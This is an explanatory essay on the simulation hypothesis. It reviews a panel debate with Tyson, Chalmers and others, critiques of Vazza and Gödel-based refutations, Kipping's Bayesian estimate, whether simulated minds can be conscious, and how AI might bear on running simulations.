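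Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper under the same title. In a companion essay, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they argue that a simulation has to be coherent only where someone is looking. Vazza had anticipated this objection. He thought that once many people share a world and do experiments in it, keeping their results consistent would quickly require a detailed model of the whole Earth. Edge and Brown call this an assertion rather than an argument, and Vazza does not calculate what an on-demand simulation with many observers would require. In a Mastodon post, Vazza (2026) stood by his result and said he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

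His paper does not rule out two other cases. He found no physical limit that would prevent the simulation of a single mind that hallucinates everything else in detail. He also tried a million imaginary universes with randomly altered physical constants and found that some could run the low-resolution simulation of Earth in real time. His calculation is a good argument against a complete physical simulation run in a universe like ours, but Bostrom had already called such a simulation infeasible in 2003.

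### An argument from logic

Another attempt at refutation uses the theorems of the logician Kurt Gödel. He proved that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic, and a computer could list them, then some true statements cannot be proved from them. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply this to a future theory of quantum gravity. They argue that no algorithm can derive certain physical facts, and conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation, since a simulation is an algorithm.

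Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer can run a process even if we cannot prove everything about it. His example is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down, yet a computer can always work out the next step. To rule out a simulation, one would have to show that physical processes could not proceed without the answer to a question like this.

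Faizal and colleagues suppose something like this. They add to physics a "truth predicate" that certifies facts no algorithm can derive, and hold that nature contains it. But their examples of undecidable questions in physics mostly concern what a system will eventually do, or what holds across a whole class of systems. Redden's reply covers these examples, so the refutation depends on the truth predicate. At the debate, Gates brought up Gödel's theorem, and Tegmark answered that it probably reflects the limits of thinking beings, while the universe "seems to know exactly what it's doing".

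Some media reported a 2017 paper by Ringel and Kovrizhin as proof that we are not simulated. The paper argued that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems. Bostrom says simulators might have quantum computers or might fake the measurements.

### Could any evidence settle the question?

Chalmers told Tyson that we will never have conclusive proof that we are not in a simulation, because any evidence we could get "could be simulated". Some press reports printed "would be simulated", which is true only if we are in a simulation. Chalmers's argument requires only that the evidence might be simulated.

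This is hard to dispute as a claim about certainty, but evidence can count without being proof. Suppose you are 50% confident that you are simulated, and you then observe something that would appear in every unsimulated world but in only one simulation in ten. Your confidence should fall to about 9%. But we cannot learn from physics how often simulators would fake the observation.

Tegmark proposed consciousness as a test. He said that if every attempt to describe it mathematically failed and we understood why, the simulation hypothesis would be ruled out. Randall asked how anyone could show that no mathematical description exists, rather than that nobody has found one yet. Tegmark answered only that a successful description would strengthen the hypothesis.

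Evidence in favour of a simulation is easier to imagine. Chalmers pictured the stars rearranging into a message of apology, and Bostrom pictured a pop-up window with a link to more information. Bostrom is very sceptical of reported "glitches", since hallucination, misremembering and fraud would produce such reports whether or not we were simulated. When an eighth-grader asked why nobody had found a glitch, Gates said our instruments might not be good enough, and noted that nobody had detected gravitational waves until the previous September.

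Bostrom also describes indirect evidence. If we learned that some hazard destroys practically every advanced civilization, his first proposition would become more likely and the simulation hypothesis less likely. If we approached technological maturity with no such danger in sight, the simulation hypothesis would become more likely and his first proposition less likely. He advises against an experiment that could reveal whether we are simulated, because simulators studying how unsimulated civilizations develop might lose interest in a civilization that knew it was simulated and shut it down.

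Randall and Gates set a stricter standard. Randall said the question was interesting only to the extent that we can test it, and that physics can rule theories out but never prove them. Gates said he didn't know how to do science without something to observe, so a programmer nobody can observe falls outside science. Peter Woit, who mocked the topic before the event, has long criticized string theory and the multiverse for lacking testable predictions. Scientific American's *Stop Asking If the Universe Is a Computer Simulation* likewise says that whether we are simulated is "not a scientific question".

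Davoudi's proposal counts as science by that standard, because a coarse enough cubic grid would have visible effects and cosmic ray observations have already ruled out some spacings. The general hypothesis does not, because its defenders can always suppose a finer grid or a cleverer simulator. Bostrom's indirect evidence can still change how probable the hypothesis is, but it concerns the fate of civilizations and would not satisfy a physicist who wants an experiment.

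### Would it matter?

Chalmers thinks a simulated world is perfectly real. If physics describes the world through mathematical structure and information, a simulation contains the same structure and information. Tyson punched him on stage, Chalmers confirmed that he felt it, and Tyson concluded that the punch was real. Bostrom likewise sees no point in saying that a simulated world isn't "really real", though it would be only part of a reality that also includes the computer and whoever built it.

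Tyson asked whether a simulator was just a secular god. Gates thought that for non-scientists there was no difference. Chalmers called the idea a naturalistic theology, in which the creator might be a teenage hacker "in the next universe up". Such a being could know everything about our universe and have complete power over it, but there is no reason to expect it to be good. Chalmers said he would refuse to worship it. Davoudi's simulator resembled the god of deism, who sets the laws and then only watches. Bostrom stresses that simulators would be subject to the laws of their own world and might be finite, so their existence would neither prove nor rule out an infinite God.

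Gates also linked the simulation idea to religion. A computer can run the same program twice, so if we are programs, he said, resurrection and eternal life become possible. Davoudi saw no use in repeating a computation and would rather change the constants of physics to see what happened. Gates objected that this might cancel his existence. An exact rerun would only repeat the same life, with no memory of the earlier run. For a longer life, the simulators would have to save a person's mind and continue it elsewhere, which Bostrom considers a real possibility.

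The panel disagreed when an audience member asked whether any of this mattered. Tegmark said being simulated would not change how he felt about everyday life, because people create their own meaning. Chalmers was excited by the idea of getting out to explore the larger universe, though Davoudi later said escape made no sense for beings bound by this universe's laws. Randall said life would feel different, much as a basketball game is less interesting to watch once you know it is over, even if you haven't heard the score. The idea that events were preprogrammed would disturb her. Tyson reluctantly agreed, and compared it to learning that the Apollo 11 capsule in a museum is a replica. Gates replied that he does science to help the species survive rather than to feel something.

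Randall's worry is about determinism rather than simulation, since an unsimulated universe with strict laws would be just as fixed in advance. A simulator who had set only the laws, as in Davoudi's picture, would have to run the program to find out what we do.

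## What did the panelists' estimates rest on, and how do AI-run simulations bear on them?

Shortly before the audience's questions, Tyson asked the panelists how likely it was that we live in a simulation, and told them to give "just a number". According to the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, Davoudi went first and declined to give one, saying she didn't have any answers. Tegmark said 17%, Gates 1% and Randall "effectively zero". Chalmers got a laugh by saying 42%, and may have been joking. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, 42 is the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, and Chalmers had already put us at level 42 of a stack of simulations. Tyson spoke last and thought the likelihood "may be very high".

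Nobody derived a number, and only Tyson gave a reason for his answer, but earlier remarks help explain some of the others. Gates had quoted Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he did not think his error-correcting codes showed that we are simulated. Randall had argued that probabilities are not well defined here. Taken literally, that is a reason to refuse to give a number, as Davoudi did, because an undefined probability isn't zero. Randall's answer makes more sense as a refusal to believe something without evidence. GE reported that in 2017, when a reporter asked whether a mix-up at the Oscars had changed her mind, she said there was "no reason to believe" that we live in a simulation. Tegmark's 17% is harder to explain, since he had criticized the only argument he presented for the hypothesis.

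*Is the Universe a Simulation?* reports that the panelists' guesses just before the debate were slightly lower, so the discussion may have had a small effect.

### Tyson's chimpanzees

Tyson based his estimate on a comparison with chimpanzees. They share about 98% of our DNA, yet the smartest can do only what a human toddler does, such as stacking boxes to reach a banana. He asked the audience to imagine a species as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. To that species, Stephen Hawking would be about as impressive as a bright preschooler. Tyson said he could easily picture such a being having created our whole lives for its own amusement.

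Tyson's argument differs from Bostrom's, which compares the number of simulated minds with the number of unsimulated ones. Tyson's comparison makes it plausible that far more intelligent beings could exist. To conclude that they probably made us, he would also need to say how many of them there are and how often they create people like us.

Some reports nevertheless credited Tyson with an argument based on the number of simulated universes. An ExtremeTech article, quoted in Slashdot's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says It's 'Very Likely' The Universe Is A Simulation*, said he reasoned that on an infinite timeline, civilizations would run an almost infinite number of them. Tyson had said something similar earlier in the evening, but only to check that he had understood Tegmark's summary of Bostrom. PBS's *Are We Living in an Ancestor Simulation?* similarly interpreted another of Tyson's examples, in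 which we are characters in an alien's computer game. Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* reported that he put the odds at 50-50, but that figure is not in the transcript.

### How to derive a number

One way to estimate the probability is to split the hypothesis into conditions and multiply their probabilities. Suppose you are 70% confident that simulated minds can be conscious, and 60% confident that, if they can, simulated minds like ours vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Your credence that most minds like ours are simulated is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. By the indifference principle, that is also roughly your credence that you are simulated. With 10% for each condition, the result is 1%.

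People can easily end up far apart when the hypothesis is split into more conditions. With five conditions, 84% confidence in each gives 42% for the whole hypothesis, 70% gives 17%, and 40% gives 1%. The panelists did not get their figures this way, but someone could reach any of them without being very confident or very doubtful about any single condition.

Chalmers (2024) later used the 1% version in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*. He was answering the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who doubts both that simulated people could be conscious and that anyone would have a motive to create many of them. Chalmers argued that even a doubter should give each of these claims a credence of at least 10%. If the claims are independent, that leaves a 1% credence that most humanlike beings are simulated, which he considered enough to take the hypothesis seriously. Godfrey-Smith (2025)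 replied in *Simulation Scenarios* and accepted 10% for conscious humanlike simulations in a broad sense.

These calculations use credences that don't assume whether we are simulated. Suppose instead that, if we are unsimulated, there is a 1% chance that a million simulated people exist for each unsimulated one. Thomas's argument then gives odds of at least 10,000 to one that we are simulated.

In 2003, Bostrom suggested dividing belief roughly evenly among his three propositions, which gives each a probability of about a third. He now avoids giving a figure, partly because it could convey "a false sense of precision".

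### Kipping's fifty-fifty

The astronomer David Kipping did derive a number, in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020). He merged Bostrom's first two propositions into a "physical hypothesis" that nobody ever simulates a reality with conscious inhabitants. Under the alternative hypothesis, a single unsimulated reality gives rise, directly or indirectly, to N simulated ones. Kipping gave each hypothesis a probability of one half because he had no evidence either way.

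If the physical hypothesis is true, we are certainly unsimulated. If the alternative is true, we live in one of N + 1 realities, and the chance that ours is the unsimulated one is 1/(N + 1). Averaging the two gives

P(unsimulated) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

With nine simulations this is 55%, and with 999 it is 50.05%. The probability that we are simulated approaches 50% as N grows but never reaches it. (Kipping's discussion section at one point reverses this and puts base reality below 50%, contrary to his own equation.)

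He then took into account that we have not created any such simulations ourselves, which barely changed the result. Each simulated reality gets only a share of its parent's computing power, so most realities are at the bottom of the hierarchy, where too little power is left to simulate conscious beings. Both hypotheses therefore lead us to expect a world like ours, which has not created such simulations.

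The result depends almost entirely on the starting assumption, because for large N the calculation returns whatever probability you first gave to the existence of simulations. In Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, Bostrom called Kipping's use of indifference "rather shaky", because one could equally well assign a probability of one-third to each of the original three propositions. Kipping regards 50% as the most generous figure, since the simulation hypothesis is more complicated and Occam's razor counts against it.

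The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considered a reason to start with a much lower probability. Rationality arguably requires us to give negligible credence to scenarios in which our senses radically deceive us, and many simulation scenarios seem to do this. But he called this inference a little too quick, because Chalmers holds that most everyday beliefs would be true in a simulation.

Kipping argues that if we ever simulate conscious beings, we are almost certainly simulated ourselves. Creating them would refute the physical hypothesis and make us one of the civilizations that run simulations, only one of which is unsimulated. If that one runs 100 simulations and the civilization in each runs 100 more, 101 civilizations run simulations, and our chance of being the unsimulated one is about 1%.

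This depends on simulated civilizations running simulations of their own. If simulators always prevent that, as Bostrom suggests they might, only the unsimulated civilization can run simulations. Creating conscious simulated people would then prove that we were not simulated.

### What the panelists have said since

Chalmers gave a more considered figure in his 2022 book *Reality+*. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel quotes him as putting the chance that we are simulated at "at least 25 percent or so". Schwitzgebel's own estimate is about 0.1% to 1%. In the Nautilus interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers said it was hard to put a probability on the hypothesis and that he wouldn't call it necessarily likely.

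Davoudi told Scientific American in 2020 that telescopes had found no preferred direction in the arrival of cosmic rays. She added that finding one would not be unequivocal evidence of a simulation, since base reality might have the same property. Chalmers had made a similar objection to her on stage.

Tyson has continued to play with the simulation idea on his podcast, StarTalk. When his co-host Chuck Nice suggested that the speed of light might stop us from reaching another galaxy, Tyson added "before they can program it", referring to the simulation's creators.

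### Could we simply be early?

Another objection is that we might live before anyone has created a simulation, in which case we can't be in one. The podcaster Joe Rogan pressed this point in a 2019 conversation with Bostrom.

Bostrom agrees we could be this early, but asks how probable it is. Suppose one unsimulated civilization lives through the early 21st century, and its descendants later run a thousand detailed simulations of that period. Then 1,001 populations see the same dates on their calendars and no conscious simulations around them. If they all conclude they are early, 1,000 of them are wrong.

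The reply works only if such simulations will eventually exist, and under either of Bostrom's first two propositions they won't. Someone who thinks nobody will ever run them can reasonably believe on that basis that we are not simulated, but our early date adds no further support.

Kipping's second calculation is flawed for the same reason. The unsimulated civilization that starts the hierarchy had a period before it ran any simulations, so a civilization without simulations could still be the unsimulated one. Kipping ruled this out because the unsimulated civilization does run simulations. The correction matters little when N is large, since it adds only one more place where we might be.

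### Can a simulated mind be conscious?

If simulated people have no experiences, we can't be among them, however many there are. On stage, Tegmark thought that in principle everything about us, even consciousness, could follow from the behaviour of quarks. He said Galileo had no idea how mathematics could explain why oranges are orange or hazelnuts hard, but physics later explained these things. Chalmers answered that science can explain how we walk and talk, but that nobody had begun to explain why doing so feels like anything from the inside. Mathematics can describe how colours relate to one another, but it may leave out "the redness of the red".

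Chalmers then considered the idea that consciousness arises when a system integrates information in the right way. He thought this would fit the simulation hypothesis naturally, because a simulation could integrate the same information. The panel associated the idea with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, but Tononi's own theory fits the hypothesis poorly. In his theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and he has argued that a conventional digital computer would not be conscious even if it simulated a brain perfectly.

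Godfrey-Smith suspects that biology matters to experience. He suggests that it may depend on electrical oscillations in neurons, which ions produce by moving across cell membranes. A computer could represent these oscillations without having them, much as it can simulate a storm without producing rain. Chalmers replied that the parts of a computer running a simulation really do affect one another, in patterns that match those among neurons. He thinks experience depends on these patterns, not on the material.

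Chalmers supports this with a thought experiment about replacing someone's neurons, one by one, with artificial parts that do the same job. The person still behaves normally and says that nothing has changed. If consciousness depended on the original biology, it would fade while the person sincerely denied it, which Chalmers finds implausible. Godfrey-Smith doubts that such parts could preserve behaviour. Chalmers answers that they need not copy neurons perfectly. Neurons are noisy, so the brain can't rely on one firing at exactly the right femtosecond.

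Chalmers suspects that neuron replacement may become possible in the coming decades and provide evidence about consciousness. It could show whether Godfrey-Smith is right that behaviour would change. But if someone with replaced neurons kept saying that everything felt the same, that would not show they were still conscious, since parts that preserve behaviour would also preserve what the person says. Chalmers favours the view that simulated minds can be conscious but accepts that the biological view is a serious possibility.

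AI systems that behave like people raise the same difficulty. In *Our Burning Questions*, an episode of his podcast StarTalk, Tyson discussed whether it matters if a mind is made of silicon or neurons, and brought up the case for defining intelligence by behaviour. Even if that definition is right, Bostrom's argument depends on minds that have experiences.

### What AI would change

AI could affect how much computing power simulations need, who runs them and who lives in them. Bostrom expects superintelligent AI to reduce the computing power needed for a convincing world. The AI could invent details when someone looks, repair inconsistencies and turn a crude model of a person's surroundings into realistic sensations. Because the simulated brains are part of the program, it could also predict where people were about to look.

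This helps to answer the objection that a convincing world would take too much computing power, but it doesn't greatly increase the number of minds that a computer can simulate. Bostrom had already assumed in 2003 that most of the computation would go to simulating brains. By his estimates, a person's senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second, while simulating the brain takes at least 10^14 operations per second. Even if generating each bit took 10,000 operations, the sensations would add only about 1% to the computation. To raise the number of minds substantially, AI would have to find a way to produce conscious minds with less computation.

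Simulators might instead use AI to fill a world with people who have no experiences. Bostrom called them "shadow-people" in 2003, and now suggests that a simulation could generate them from stored statistical patterns. Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation of a single city, where all news from outside is fake and travellers return with false memories. He also helped build a language model that imitates the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and some people could not tell its short answers from Dennett's.

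Chalmers doubts that a simulation of a whole city could rely on crude stand-ins for the people outside it. If someone in New York remembers a long video call with a friend in California, the simulation had to produce the friend's half of the conversation. A poor imitation would be easy to detect, and a good one might amount to a full simulation of the friend. The friend also knows other people, so the simulation would soon have to include much of the world. He adds that it is far from clear whether anything could behave convincingly like a human without being conscious.

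If unconscious stand-ins are possible, using them reduces the computation needed to simulate a populated world, but each such world adds few minds to Bostrom's count. A million simulations with one conscious person in each contain a million minds, while a million ancestor simulations contain about 10^17. Chalmers similarly argues that even if tiny simulations are a million times as common as ones containing billions of people, about a thousand times as many people live in the large ones.

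The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that our simulator, if we have one, is very likely an AI system, and Chalmers finds this plausible. She expects it to share the biases and misinformation of present systems. Chalmers hopes that an AI able to simulate a universe would have overcome them, though he admits that our world contains plenty of both.

Whether an AI would want to run simulations of people like us bears on Bostrom's second proposition. Chalmers points out that people already use simulations for science, engineering and prediction, and thinks simulators could have the same motives. Bostrom adds that the possibility of being simulated might affect what a superintelligence chooses to do. He thinks this possibility also bears on how we should create one, which he discusses in his 2024 manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*.

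Finally, the simulated minds have to be like ours. A trillion conscious AI assistants, each aware that it is a program answering questions, would greatly outnumber humans, but you could tell that you were not one of them, just as Randall can tell that she isn't Chinese. Bostrom concentrated on ancestor simulations because he was less sure that indifference applies between very different kinds of observers. An AI-generated world would therefore count towards his third proposition only if its inhabitants were conscious and their lives seemed to them like human lives in a world like ours. Even then, it would take a great many such inhabitants to outnumber unsimulated people.
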